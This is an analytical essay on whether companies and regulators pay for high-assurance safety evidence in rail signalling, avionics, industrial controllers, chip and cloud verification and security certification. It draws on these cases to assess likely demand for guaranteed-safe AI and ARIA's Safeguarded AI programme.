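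In August 1999 the government laid regulations before Parliament for a cheaper alternative to ATP, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), with a cost-benefit assessment mentioned in Hansard (2000). TPWS brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches a fitted signal too fast, but it doesn't supervise speed continuously as ATP does. Two months later, 31 people died at Ladbroke Grove when another train passed a red signal. TPWS also had a high cost per life saved, but Maidment says in *'The Toss of a Coin', Chapter 13 / 2* that research on human error was one reason for funding it anyway.

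### An obligation with grants attached

The EU required railways to install ETCS, the train-control system described earlier, and offered grants, but they were slow to comply. The European Court of Auditors' *A single European rail traffic management system* (2017) examined the wider ERTMS programme, which combines ETCS with the railways' radio network. Railway Pro quotes the auditors' finding that deployment was "at a low level" and a patchwork. The industry generally accepted the idea of a common system, but many infrastructure managers and train operators were reluctant to invest because the system was expensive and they had no business case of their own.

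The trade press later reported that only 19% of EU vehicles had ETCS on board, citing the EY and Ineco study of refit costs.

The auditors said that EU money could cover only a limited part of the investment. For a fleet of 20 international vehicles, the grant rates mentioned earlier would cover about €150,000 per vehicle, or 40% of the Commission's average unit cost, and the operator would have to pay the remaining €218,000. Like the capped German subsidy for radios, such a grant reduces the operator's cost but does not make the purchase profitable.

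An operator that declines to pay the €218,000 isn't necessarily turning down safety. Most of its trains already have a national protection system, and the auditors noted that many of these systems have years of useful life left. The main benefit of replacing them is that trains can cross borders without carrying several systems, which matters little to an operator that stays in one country. ETCS also works only when both the train and the track are equipped for it, so train operators and track managers each have a reason to wait for the other.

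When the European Rail Freight Association (2017) welcomed the audit, it strongly supported a single signalling system for Europe but complained that the companies facing the costs had no business case. Governments responded in the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on Special report no 13/2017* (2018) that ERTMS was essential to EU transport policy. The slow uptake is therefore good evidence that operators won't pay for a public benefit, but only weak evidence about what they would pay for safety itself.

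### Moving logic from software to hardware

For years, avionics suppliers could avoid the software standard without giving up the function. Engineers can write a pitch limiter, for example, as a program that runs on a processor, or build the same logic into a programmable chip such as an FPGA, whose circuits they configure after manufacture. They write code in either case and can make the same mistakes. But DO-178B, published in 1992, covered only the program and treated hardware as something engineers could check when they tested the whole system.

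According to Hilderman, the exemption led suppliers to move functions from software to hardware to avoid software certification. If this is right, it is unusually direct evidence of how much suppliers valued the certificate, because they kept the functions without producing the safety evidence that certification required. However, nobody seems to have counted the functions that were moved, and Hilderman's firm sells training in the hardware standard that ended the exemption.

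Afuzion also gives more innocent reasons for using programmable chips. Its *DO-254 Intro, Compliance* says that they had acquired modern development tools, were easy to update, and could be faster than software. A supplier might have chosen a chip for these reasons, with lighter paperwork as a bonus. It could also have avoided certification but kept most of the assurance by testing the chip as thoroughly as it would have tested a program.

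*Order 8110.105B and the Evolution of Guidance Surrounding DO-254* describes how DO-254, the hardware standard, appeared in April 2000 after more than six years of committee work. The FAA formally recognised it only in June 2005, 13 years after DO-178B. In the meantime, the authorities still imposed similar requirements on particular aircraft programmes, and sometimes applied DO-178B itself to the chips. The FAA's current guidance, *AC 20-152A*, covers custom chips that contribute to functions at levels A, B and C.

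### The 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, when Airbus was already taking large orders for the A320neo, a version of its rival aircraft with more efficient engines. Boeing chose to amend the 737's 1967 type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design, rather than design a new aircraft and apply for a new certificate. Under FAA rules, a company that amends a certificate must meet current requirements for the parts it changes significantly, but can keep older ones for parts the change doesn't affect or where meeting the new ones would be impractical. The FAA allowed such an exception for some modern requirements on crew alerts. According to press reports in 2019, Boeing had estimated that full compliance would cost more than $10 billion.

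Airlines also wanted continuity. Congressional investigators reported in September 2020 that Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training before flying the MAX. Southwest had a large fleet of older 737s, so the training would have been expensive. By agreeing on the discount, Southwest put a price on avoiding additional safety requirements.

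Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor caused a new flight control function, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly. Because MCAS was new, it had to meet current rules even under the amended certificate, but its safety assessment was flawed. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had classed unintended operation of MCAS as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would respond quickly. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, a deception that kept the function out of the training requirements.

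By January 2020, Boeing expected the grounding of the MAX to cost it more than $18 billion. It had strong commercial reasons to want a safe aircraft, and a more cautious assessment of MCAS would have cost a tiny fraction of that sum. Boeing's choices show that a company's *a* can fall well below the level that would serve its own interests, especially when a competitor is ahead and the risk looks remote. These choices are weaker evidence against amended certificates themselves, because an old design also has decades of service experience.

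### What a refusal leaves open

A company that won't buy a safety system on its own may still favor a rule that makes its competitors buy it too. Suppose a safety system would cost each of two competing freight railroads $100 million a year and prevent $70 million of accident losses. If only one installs it, it can't raise its prices without losing customers, so it ends up $30 million worse off. If a rule makes both install it, each can recover $60 million through higher prices and ends up $30 million better off.

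Companies in this position ought to lobby for a rule, but the American railroads' association called the PTC deadline "arbitrary, unworkable and unrealistic" (Progressive Railroading, 2015). However, the rule didn't bind competing trucking companies, which carry much of the same freight. FreightWaves' *AAR slams "hypocrisy" as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included* describes the association complaining about this disparity in 2026, when a transport bill combined new safety mandates for railroads with a federal framework for autonomous trucks. The association's president credited "sustained private investment" for the industry's record safety in 2025, but some of that investment was in PTC, which the rule required.

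In 1998 the Federal Railroad Administration explained that passenger operators couldn't make their lines much safer unless the freight companies that shared the track invested too. It also worried that an expensive mandate would force passenger services to close and send travellers onto the roads, which were more dangerous. In aviation, Airbus had the same advantage as Boeing because the A320neo was also an amendment of an older design, so an airline couldn't get the latest rules applied to the whole aircraft by choosing it instead.

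Price matters as much as competition. A railroad that won't spend $285 million to save a life may be willing to spend $6 million, and the cost of PTC doesn't show how it would respond to an offer at that price. In Britain, the same people who rejected ATP as too expensive accepted a cheaper system that was still expensive by their usual standards. Buyers also spend more when a safety system has everyday uses. The Federal Railroad Administration believed that PATH, a commuter railroad between New York and New Jersey, would have adopted PTC for business reasons even without a law. PATH was considering a system similar to those used on metros, which can let trains run closer together.

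Neither explanation fits the hardware loophole well. DO-178B bound every supplier of avionics software equally, so none had to fear a rival who skipped it, and suppliers were already paying to comply for many products. If researchers could show that suppliers used the loophole mainly to avoid that cost, and tested the chips less thoroughly as a result, that would be stronger evidence against private demand than the $15 billion spent reluctantly on PTC.

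## High assurance bought where no law requires it

A company may resist a rule because of the cost of complying or because of its competitors, so a purchase that no rule requires should be easier to interpret. Possible examples come from light aircraft, factories, microchips, cloud computing and security products, although in some of these markets a rule applies further along the supply chain.

### Cockpit displays with and without the paperwork

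In the United States, the owner of a factory-built light aircraft can normally install a new flight instrument only under an FAA approval. The builder of an "experimental" aircraft, a category that includes most home-built machines, can install almost anything. Some manufacturers sell the same display to both groups, and comparing the two prices is the closest avionics comes to pricing certification alone.

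Garmin's G5 is a small electronic instrument that replaces the mechanical dial showing whether an aircraft's wings are level. Trescott's *Low Cost, Garmin G5 Electronic Flight Instrument* lists a starting price of $1,199 for the experimental version and about $2,500 for the certified one. The certified price included a mounting kit, a compass sensor and a backup battery. Garmin's 2023 *Experimental Solutions Pricing Worksheet* lists these parts separately, for a total of $784 at the lower of its two prices. With these parts added to the experimental version, the certified one costs about a quarter more.

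The retailer Aircraft Spruce tells customers that the two versions are the same physical unit with different software. The experimental one can switch between the attitude and heading displays, while the certified one is locked to a single function. AVweb's *Garmin Announces STC For Its Experimental G5 Flight Instrument* (2016) adds that the certified version could not connect to an autopilot at launch. Buyers of the certified version therefore paid more for fewer functions, but they also got a label showing FAA approval to manufacture the part, permission to install it, and the option to buy an official airworthiness form. Some of the extra money probably went to dealers, because Garmin sold the certified version only through its dealer network.

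Garmin's larger G3X Touch display and a rival system from Dynon allow similar comparisons.

| Product | Experimental | Certified | Extra for certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garmin G5 with accessories | about $1,980 | about $2,500 | 26% |
| Garmin G3X Touch, 7-inch, with sensors | about $5,970 | $7,995 | 34% |
| Garmin G3X Touch, 10.6-inch, with sensors | about $7,040 | $9,995 | 42% |
| Dynon SkyView HDX, full panel | about $16,000 | about $18,000 | 13% |

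The experimental totals for Garmin are sums of separate parts. The experimental G3X prices are from 2023, while the certified ones come from AVweb's *AEA*, which covered the launch in 2019. The price of a bare G5 rose by about 25% between 2016 and 2023. If the experimental G3X's price rose as much after 2019, the certified version cost about 70% to 80% more than the experimental one at launch. That is closer to the rule of thumb in *Dynon to certify SkyView HDX*, from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), that certified avionics often cost twice as much as experimental versions.

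Dynon chose to charge the same for its certified and experimental products. Its press release, published by AviationPros as *Dynon Avionics Receives First FAA STC for Installation of SkyView HDX*, lists the approval for a Cessna 172 at $2,000, separate from the equipment. A post in the Dynon user forum thread *Now Approved* says that the certified products work identically but have different part numbers, and that owners of certified aircraft can't install used experimental ones. These owners therefore pay for the approval and for equipment with a certified part number.

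Only builders of experimental aircraft can choose freely between the certified and uncertified versions, and nobody seems to have surveyed them. Flying reported that Dynon's products were already in more than 20,000 aircraft, mostly amateur-built, when the company announced its first certified version of SkyView. Those owners could have bought certified equipment from another manufacturer. In Ballenger's *Garmin G5* (2023), a thread on a forum for owners of one type of small aircraft, another member asked why anyone would buy the certified version if the experimental one were legal. This is only an anecdote, and the uncertified G5 also does more, so even a builder who valued certification might have chosen it.

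A change in the rules provides better evidence. Certified avionics traditionally had to meet a technical standard order, an FAA minimum performance standard with its own tests and documents. According to AOPA's *Flying the Garmin G3X Touch*, the association began working with the FAA and manufacturers in 2015 on ways to approve equipment without such an order. Manufacturers responded with what AOPA calls a flood of cheaper products. AOPA argues that the older process adds greatly to the cost but not necessarily much to safety. It campaigns for aircraft owners, so it is not neutral, but those owners would also be in the aircraft if a display failed.

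The same article suggests that pilots value protection they can see working. The demonstration aircraft had three independent sources of attitude information. Garmin's representative switched off two of the displays in turn, and each time the autopilot worked again once it was re-engaged, using data from a display that was still on. Adding a 7-inch display to the 10.6-inch one raised the list price by $4,870, and the writer expected most owners to want more than a single small screen. Owners who pay for a second display may just want more information in view, but they also get a backup. Records of how Garmin tested the first display are much less useful to them.

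The extra cost of certifying equipment for light aircraft is a poor guide to airliners. Avionics News (2022), a trade magazine, rated the difficulty of certification at 1 for experimental aircraft, 3 for single-engine piston aircraft and 10 for airliners. An owner who won't pay a few hundred dollars for a label might still value the evidence behind an airliner's flight controls.

### Safety controllers at the price of ordinary ones

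A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged computer that runs factory machines. A safety PLC also handles functions that protect people, such as stopping a press when a worker's hand breaks a light beam. It typically uses two independent channels that check each other, and puts the machine into a safe state if they disagree.

The price difference has almost disappeared for some models, as listings from three distributors show.

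| Distributor and product | Standard | Safety version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Coast's *Allen-Bradley 1756-L83E ControlLogix 10 MB Controller* and *Allen Bradley 1756-L83ES Guardlogix 5580 Controller* | $18,740 | $18,647 | −0.5% |
| Steiner Electric's *Siemens 6ES75152AN030AB0* and *Siemens 6ES75152FN030AB0* | $4,930 | $5,155 | 4.6% |
| Omnical's *Siemens 6ES75152AN030AB0* and *Siemens 6ES75152FN030AB0* | €3,144 | €3,533 | 12.4% |

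The Siemens safety model also has 50% more program memory than the standard one, and the prices in each Siemens pair come from listings in different months, so price differences of a few per cent mean little. In Control Design's *From redundancy to reliability* (2025), an engineer at a metals plant also mentions a manufacturer that now charges the same for safety and standard models.

Mass production probably explains most of this. In the invented cockpit example, certification cost $20 million and added $20,000 to each of 1,000 displays, but the same amount spread over 200,000 controllers would add $100 to each. Control Design notes that programming a safety PLC may also cost more, and that any change to the safety program alters a digital signature that the controller checks, so engineers can't modify it casually. *Should you use a safety PLC or a standard PLC*, an article promoting an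 ABB product, suggests that a standard controller with a safety relay may be cheaper for a machine with one emergency stop and a light curtain. A safety PLC can save money on hardware and wiring once the system has to monitor more than three inputs.

Buyers of safety controllers have less choice than the prices alone suggest. Employers generally have a legal duty to protect workers from dangerous machinery, although the law usually lets them choose the controller. Control Design says that many customers must meet IEC 61508 or ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. Customers can write these standards into contracts, and insurers can ask about them. According to Efficient Plant's *Safety PLCs Pay Off*, many plants have used pairs of ordinary controllers to comply with regulatory standards, which takes custom software and extra engineering. The safety PLC replaces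 that arrangement, so part of its appeal is cheaper compliance. Rockwell Automation's *ControlLogix SIL 2* likewise promotes the SIL 2 certification of the company's standard controllers as a cost-effective way to meet "growing standards requirements".

Control Design reports that many machine builders now fit safety PLCs by default, because planning a machine around one is easier than adding safety functions later. A builder who does this on a machine that doesn't need one is buying high assurance voluntarily, but probably for convenience and at almost no extra cost. The practice shows that buyers accept SIL-rated equipment when it is nearly free, but not that they would pay the 40% extra that Solcept's rule of thumb gives for developing software to the highest safety levels.

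### Intel after the division bug

Intel could sell its Pentium processor without any authority's approval. In 1994 a mathematics professor, Thomas Nicely, discovered that the chip sometimes divided incorrectly. For 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727, it returned about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

The chip calculated each quotient using a table built into its circuits. Intel said that a faulty script had left five entries out of this table. Ken Shirriff examined the silicon for *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) and found 16 missing entries, five of which caused wrong answers. He traced the omission to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition, not to the script. If he is right, a proof that the circuit matched the definition would have succeeded despite the bug, whereas an attempt to prove that the circuit divided correctly would have failed and exposed it.

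Intel called the Pentium FDIV bug "extremely minor". It estimated that a typical user would get a wrong answer once in 27,000 years, according to Tom's Hardware's *30-year-old Pentium FDIV bug tracked down in the silicon*. IBM said that it could happen every 24 days and stopped selling computers with the chip. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 400,000, though IBM also made processors and so had an interest in the matter. After weeks of mockery, Intel agreed to replace everyone's faulty chips. Its 1994 annual report recorded a $475 million charge for replacements and written-off stock.

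According to Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of an online encyclopedia, formal methods later found a number of Intel bugs that could have led to a similar recall, and Intel eventually made formal verification its main way to validate entire processor designs. This is weak evidence of Intel's reasoning, but the expected savings alone make a persuasive case for proof. If proof reduces the chance of another $475 million recall by just one percentage point, it saves $4.75 million on average. At the $50 an hour used earlier for seL4, that would pay for 52 person-years of work, more than twice what the seL4 proof took. Intel also reuses its proof tools across chip generations.

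Intel's most plausible motive was to avoid losses. Few customers could have judged a proof, and there is no sign that they paid extra for chips that had one. But they reacted strongly to a fault that most of them would never have noticed in their own work. They wanted to be able to trust the chip, which is close to wanting assurance, and Intel paid when it lost that trust. Liability law may have added to the pressure, though bad publicity and IBM's decision had already made it expensive to refuse replacements.

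### Amazon's proofs in the cloud

Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents storage and computing power to other companies, have used formal specification and model checking on difficult designs since 2011, according to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*. An engineer writes a short mathematical description of a design, and a program explores every sequence of events the description allows, usually for a small version of the system.

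In an invented example, a storage service keeps three copies of a file, on servers A, B and C, and confirms a change once two servers have stored it. A and B store a new version, so the service confirms the change to the customer. Then A fails, and a repair program restores it by copying the file from whichever server responds first, in this case C. Now A and C both hold the old version, and if B fails, the customer's change is lost. Each step looks harmless and testers may never try this order, but at Amazon's scale rare sequences occur. A model checker would find this sequence because it tries every possible one.

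Amazon's engineers explain in the paper that they need high availability on inexpensive infrastructure while the business keeps growing. AWS's *An unexpected discovery* adds that verified code is often faster than the code it replaces. Bugs that engineers fix during verification can also slow programs down, and a proof gives them the confidence to try more aggressive optimisations. AWS News' *An unexpected discovery* (2024), a summary of that post, says that AWS's access-control engine became 50% faster after the company verified and optimised it. If the same servers can handle 50% more requests, AWS needs a third fewer of them for this job. As with MTU's compiler, part of the benefit of the proof is speed, so AWS would have a reason to want it even if no customer asked about safety.

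Some customers seem to ask for high assurance even where no law requires it. Moy's *Amazon Relies on Formal Methods for the Security of AWS* reports on a talk by Byron Cook, who founded Amazon's automated reasoning group. The group grew to more than 20 people in four years to meet demand inside AWS, and Cook said some customers value the results highly. Moy's employer, AdaCore, sells proof tools.

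Customers also run proofs themselves. *One-Click Formal Methods* describes tools that check whether a customer's access settings obey its governance rules, and says that AWS customers use them millions of times a day. A company might have a rule that nobody outside the payroll department can read salary files. A test would try a few employees' accounts, but the tool considers every request the settings could allow. This is the clearest case of ordinary customers using proof, but because each proof takes only one click, their use of it is weak evidence of what they would pay. Some of the governance rules surely come from regulators and auditors, so compliance explains part of this demand too.

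Nearly all this evidence comes from people who built the tools. REF 2021, the British government's assessment of university research, contains a case study crediting Cook's work with improving security and trust for a million AWS business customers. But Cook was a professor at the university that submitted it, and universities use such case studies to win funding. None of these accounts gives the cost of the proofs or describes a project where they weren't worth the money. The speed gains are easier to believe than the claims about trust, since AWS can measure speed directly and pays for the servers.

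### Security certificates for government buyers

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of information technology, such as firewalls and operating systems. Its seven evaluation assurance levels run from EAL1, which requires functional tests, to EAL7, which requires a formally verified design. Vendors pay accredited laboratories to carry out the evaluations.

GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006) explains that two American agencies set up the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) in 1997 to increase confidence in commercial security products. Its laboratories evaluate products for national security systems, including those that hold classified information. GAO collected sample costs to vendors by level, but only for EAL2 to EAL4. At EAL4, a vendor commonly spends hundreds of thousands of dollars. Comparable public figures for EAL6 and EAL7 are hard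 to find, partly because so few products reach those levels. Products at EAL7 include data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. The operating system INTEGRITY-178B reached an enhanced version of EAL6 in 2008, but its maker had already developed it to meet level A in avionics, so some of the evidence had been produced to satisfy an earlier mandate.

Vendors seek evaluation largely because a procurement rule requires it for sales to the defence and intelligence agencies, much as avionics makers need certification to sell their products. But the government writes that rule for its own purchases and suffers if a product leaks secrets, so the rule reflects its own demand for assurance. As a buyer, it is too large and dispersed to rely on each purchasing officer's judgement. NIAP (2023) tells agencies that evaluated products spare them further testing at their own expense,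 so the scheme also works as the independent third party that the National Research Council recommended for buyers who can't judge evidence themselves.

Even this buyer struggled to tell how much security it was getting. Nextgov's *GAO* (2006) reports that auditors found the process too slow and criticised NIAP for offering no metrics or evidence that evaluation made products more secure. In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), the computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro, a leading critic of the scheme, said it brought some benefit but was "not cost-effective". NIAP has since moved to protection profiles, which are standard lists of security requirements for each kind of product. Its brochure promotes them to vendors as faster, cheaper and more predictable. A buyer that greatly valued the highest levels would more likely have pressed vendors to move up towards EAL7.

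Purchases by civilian agencies and private companies would be a better test, because the national security requirement doesn't bind them. In 2006 GAO considered extending the requirement to other federal systems and warned that this could strain the programme's resources. It also said that NIAP had done too little to educate agencies and vendors. Low demand outside national security would therefore be hard to interpret, because some buyers may not have known about the scheme.

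### Who loses when the product fails

| Case | Who pays for assurance | Who bears the loss from failure | How visible failure is | Main motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified cockpit displays | Aircraft owner | Pilot and passengers | Obvious in flight, but rare | Rule |
| Safety controllers | Machine builder or plant | Injured worker, and the employer through compensation and lost production | Obvious once someone is hurt | Rule in another form, and convenience |
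| Intel's verification | Intel | Intel, through replacements and lost reputation | Anyone could repeat the faulty division | Avoided loss |
| Amazon's automated reasoning | Amazon | Customers, then Amazon if they leave | Outages at once, security flaws perhaps never | Avoided loss, faster code and some customer demand |
| Common Criteria | Vendor, which tries to recover it in the price | Government agencies and the people they protect | Often hidden, since spies don't announce themselves | Procurement rule |

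Intel and Amazon are the clearest examples of companies that invest in high assurance voluntarily. Both produce it for their own use and don't need an outsider to accept it, so they avoid much of the cost that burdened the railways. A single mistake could also cost them a great deal, because a chip bug is repeated in every copy and many customers depend on the same access-control engine. The seL4 kernel is a different case, because a publicly funded research institute paid for its proof.

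A proof costs the same however many copies of a product are sold, so it is easier to justify for products sold in large numbers. Suppose a proof costs $5 million and reduces the chance of a serious fault by five percentage points. If the product is a $1,000 instrument with 1,000 copies in use, replacing them all costs $1 million, so the proof saves $50,000 on average and isn't worth buying. If the product is a $100 chip with five million copies in use, replacing them all costs $500 million, so the proof saves $25 million on average. Aircraft and signalling systems also sell in small numbers, but their failures can kill people, which makes a proof worth more to the manufacturer if it has to bear that loss.

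Bearing the loss isn't enough to create demand for evidence, though. Pilots of light aircraft have the most to lose, yet they seem content with uncertified displays. They may reasonably think that a well-known manufacturer's instrument is already good, and that a backup protects them better than another test report would. Evidence is worth buying only if it reduces the buyer's own losses by more than the alternatives would at the same price.

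Companies can also misjudge a loss until it happens, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX and Intel did with a bug it considered trivial until customers forced it to pay. They can fail to foresee the benefits too, and AWS describes its gains in speed as an unexpected discovery. Voluntary spending therefore shows what a company believed about its risks and rewards at the time. Assurance suppliers may find it easier to sell to companies whose competitors have recently had an expensive failure.

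## Whether the demand carries over to guaranteed-safe AI

Intel and Amazon pay for proofs that protect their own products, and they don't need anyone's permission to rely on those proofs. Developers of guaranteed-safe AI have different customers in mind, such as grid operators and drug makers, who can't hand a critical decision to a system that is only probably safe. These customers look more like airlines and railways, so certification spending in those industries seems a natural guide to demand, although the developers themselves have relied on other arguments.

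### What proponents expect buyers to gain

The idea began as a plan for surviving advanced AI, with no customers in it. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes online as davidad, published it in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He wanted an AI system that could end the period in which somebody's AI might cause a catastrophe, without being a catastrophe itself. The plan rested on four hypotheses:

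- People can build a scientific model of the world that is accurate enough for the purpose and that they still understand.
- A limited set of safety conditions would make human survival likely.
- AI can help to check a system against the model and those conditions.
- Training can produce systems that stop after a fixed time.

The only economic condition concerned the checking, which had to become feasible soon enough for the change to be a "strong Pareto improvement" for a coalition able to carry it out, meaning that members would gain and none would lose. The members would be whoever controlled AI development, not the buyers of a product.

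*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation by Kolly and Segerie that Dalrymple proofread, listed cost among the plan's main drawbacks. Leading AI companies would have to stop building larger models for at least a year. The roadmap had companies starting their first projects at the end of 2023, making formal commitments by 2028 at the latest and joining an international consortium by 2029. Kolly and Segerie argued that people can build very complicated things safely, pointing out that some Airbus models and all of EDF's more than 50 nuclear plants had avoided severe accidents. They made no claim about what buyers would pay.

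Companies have an incentive to skip expensive safety measures, and they must pay for a thorough set of tests again for each new model. Dalrymple and colleagues, who defined guaranteed-safe AI in a 2024 paper, expect much of the cost of guarantees to come only once. After somebody has written a good specification and built tools that can handle large systems, checking the next model against the same specification should be much cheaper. They also expect guarantees to help outsiders such as regulators, who can read and challenge a written specification, as they already can with the assumptions behind a nuclear plant's risk assessment.

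By then Dalrymple had a budget, because he ran the Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. In the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), he set out to answer three objections: that nobody can specify safety in the real world, that an AI system trained to satisfy such a specification wouldn't be competitive, and that nobody would use one even if it existed. To answer the last, he wanted an organisation to keep a guaranteed system in production use. He looked for applications where unreliability was holding back AI, where the science was well understood, and where better control could bring benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. The programme was to end with a demonstration in a field where full deployment would have a net present value of billions of pounds.

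Dalrymple built a small model of why rival AI developers might agree to use only guaranteed-safe systems for a while. In the model, developers give up most of AI's value until the research is finished and then get all of it. He discounts future value at 5.33% a year, the US Federal Reserve's interest rate at the time. He reports that developers would keep about 66% of AI's total discounted value if the research took ten years and guaranteed-safe systems earned 16.9% of what unrestricted AI would earn in the meantime.

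| Dalrymple's scenario | Years of research | Value of guaranteed systems meanwhile | Total value kept | Total kept if they earned nothing meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How people saw the plan in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 23% | 21% |
| How they would see it after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 54% | 51% |
| How it would really be after a successful programme | 10 | 16.9% | 66% | 59% |

In the model, early sales add two to seven percentage points, while a shorter wait adds nearly 40. Rivals therefore have a reason to cooperate if the research is quick, and only a small market is needed in the meantime. The years and percentages are Dalrymple's assumptions, so they are not evidence that anyone would buy.

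The case that guaranteed-safe AI would find customers is clearest in the later texts. When ARIA (2024) announced the programme, ARIA's chief executive, Ilan Gur, said that people would benefit from AI only if they could verify and rely on its outputs. After a power cut paralysed Spain and Portugal in April 2025, Dalrymple (2025) argued in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* that "probably safe" isn't good enough for energy grids and that AI needs mathematical guarantees to fulfil its potential there. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as the programme's director, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis, from May 2026, that without better verification we may both fail to prevent security incidents and miss out on useful AI because people don't trust it enough to adopt it. She expects benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year in uses such as balancing energy grids,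 managing supply chains and designing clinical trials.

An annual benefit of £200 million, continued for ever, is worth about £3.8 billion today at Dalrymple's discount rate, which is on the same scale as the earlier promise of billions. Both figures are targets for choosing applications, and neither comes from a survey of buyers. Both cover the whole benefit of using AI in a field, so a supplier of guarantees could charge only for the part that depends on the guarantee.

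None of these texts bases an argument on certification spending. The closest passage, in the 2024 paper, cites existing safety certification only as a standard that critical AI ought to meet. The belief that such spending shows a ready market for guaranteed-safe AI therefore shouldn't be attributed to Dalrymple or Ammann, and evidence against it doesn't refute their own claim that guarantees would open up uses now closed to AI.

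### What ARIA has tried so far

ARIA has backed Safeguarded AI with £59 million. The original plan had three parts, covering mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. The first call offered £3.5 million for theory. The largest award, £18 million, was to go to one non-profit organisation that would train AI systems to use the tools. ARIA funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals for that award.

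ARIA never made the award. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He therefore thought that many of the abilities he had meant to pay for would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably select none of the teams. When he told colleagues this shortly before applications closed, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they shouldn't stop at once. The agency cancelled the competition and moved the money to the tools.

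ARIA next cut back the industrial applications, dropping the planned second round of projects and letting the first run to completion, with possible extensions for a few teams. The projects were meant to run AI in real physical systems with quantitative guarantees, and so to show a safer way of deploying powerful AI than selling general access to a chatbot. According to the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make dangerous dual-use AI openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement to deploy AI only behind such safeguards had also become less likely.

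ARIA turned to cybersecurity. It is spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to help prove that software and hardware are secure, including systems for containing AI agents and code on millions of Android phones. Another call, with no fixed deadline, is open to teams that will work in eight-week cycles while attackers chosen by ARIA try to break what they build. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann hasn't decided whether to invite more applications that year.

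This record doesn't show that industrial customers turned guaranteed-safe AI down. ARIA's stated reasons concerned the pace of AI and the politics of restricting it. But the most important test of demand, an organisation relying on a guaranteed system in production, has been put off just as the programme was approaching it. The closest thing to market research came from HASH, a start-up that interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built mathematical models of their processes. ARIA says the team identified the most promising uses and is working with industrial partners to build and test them, but doesn't mention anyone paying.

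Most of the cybersecurity work also concerns a different product. A proof that phone software has no exploitable flaw is a guarantee about ordinary code, even if AI wrote both the code and the proof. The proof requires assumptions about what an attacker can do, but not a model of how an AI system's decisions would affect a power grid or a railway. Strong sales of verified software would fit the pattern at Intel and Amazon, but would be weak evidence that grid operators want a guaranteed AI controller. Dalrymple gave fast feedback in information technology as a reason for the move, which suggests he expected industrial customers to take longer.

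### What authorities accept from machine learning now

Aviation authorities have done the most to accommodate AI. In 2024 EASA, the European agency, published guidance for AI systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but not for systems that act largely alone. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and invited comments until February 2026.

Its central requirement is "learning assurance". The applicant defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the training data cover them, keeps separate data for testing, estimates how much worse the system could perform on data it hasn't seen, and documents each step. As under DO-178C, most of the evidence concerns how carefully the team worked. The estimate for unseen data is nearer to a quantitative guarantee, but it usually holds only if the new data resemble the old.

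SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for the aerospace industry, began work in 2019 on a joint process standard for AI (ARP6983 in America, ED-324 in Europe). They concentrated first on models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. The FAA's 2024 roadmap likewise separates AI that has finished learning from AI that keeps learning in use, since an authority can at least examine a fixed system before approving it.

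Railways have done less to accommodate AI. The draft AI amendment to EN 50716 does not change the standard's technical requirements. IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, in an entry that predates modern machine learning.

In 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI that sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop class I under the existing safety standards. Class II doesn't fit those standards, but engineers can say which properties it needs and find other ways to demonstrate them. They can't yet do this for class III. The report also grades AI by use, from making safety decisions, which is the most demanding, to tasks that other equipment keeps completely separate from safety. The report contains no requirements, so companies can't certify products against it,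 but the committee is preparing a specification, TS 22440, that should contain some. A guarantee relative to a world model could be another way to demonstrate the properties class II needs, and might even move some systems out of class III.

In a joint paper on AI published in September 2024, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators noted that nuclear standards didn't yet deal specifically with AI, and that developers would find it hard to quantify how often an AI component would fail. They advised limiting the harm a failure could do, for example by keeping AI separate from conventional systems that can act without it. The plant would then get its safety from a simpler system, as with the hardwired backup at Hinkley Point C.

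### What admission would be worth

The strongest argument for a market rests on these restrictions. In the floor argument, a company can always reach the required level *m* if it spends enough. For machine learning in the most critical functions, there is often no such level, because no authority has said what evidence would be enough. A guarantee that authorities accepted would set that level, and the buyer would be paying for permission to use AI where it is now barred.

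This argument doesn't need customers who care about assurance for its own sake. Ontario Hydro paid for the Darlington inspection to get its reactor running, although its engineers thought the software was adequate without it. An operator that stood to gain as much from an AI controller would have a similar reason to pay for a proof, even if it regarded the proof as paperwork. The record of compliance spending supports the argument because it shows that operators will pay a great deal for approval when the approval is worth more to them than the evidence costs.

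The price an operator would pay for guaranteed-safe AI also depends on how much of the benefit it could get without the guarantee. Suppose that, at the invented railway junction, an AI system that chooses the order of trains could save the operator £10 million a year. A conventional SIL 4 interlocking already prevents conflicting routes. If the AI can only propose routes and the interlocking rejects unsafe ones, the AI's mistakes cause delays but no collisions. The operator might get £8 million of the benefit this way, but would get the rest only if the AI could also shorten the safety margins between trains.

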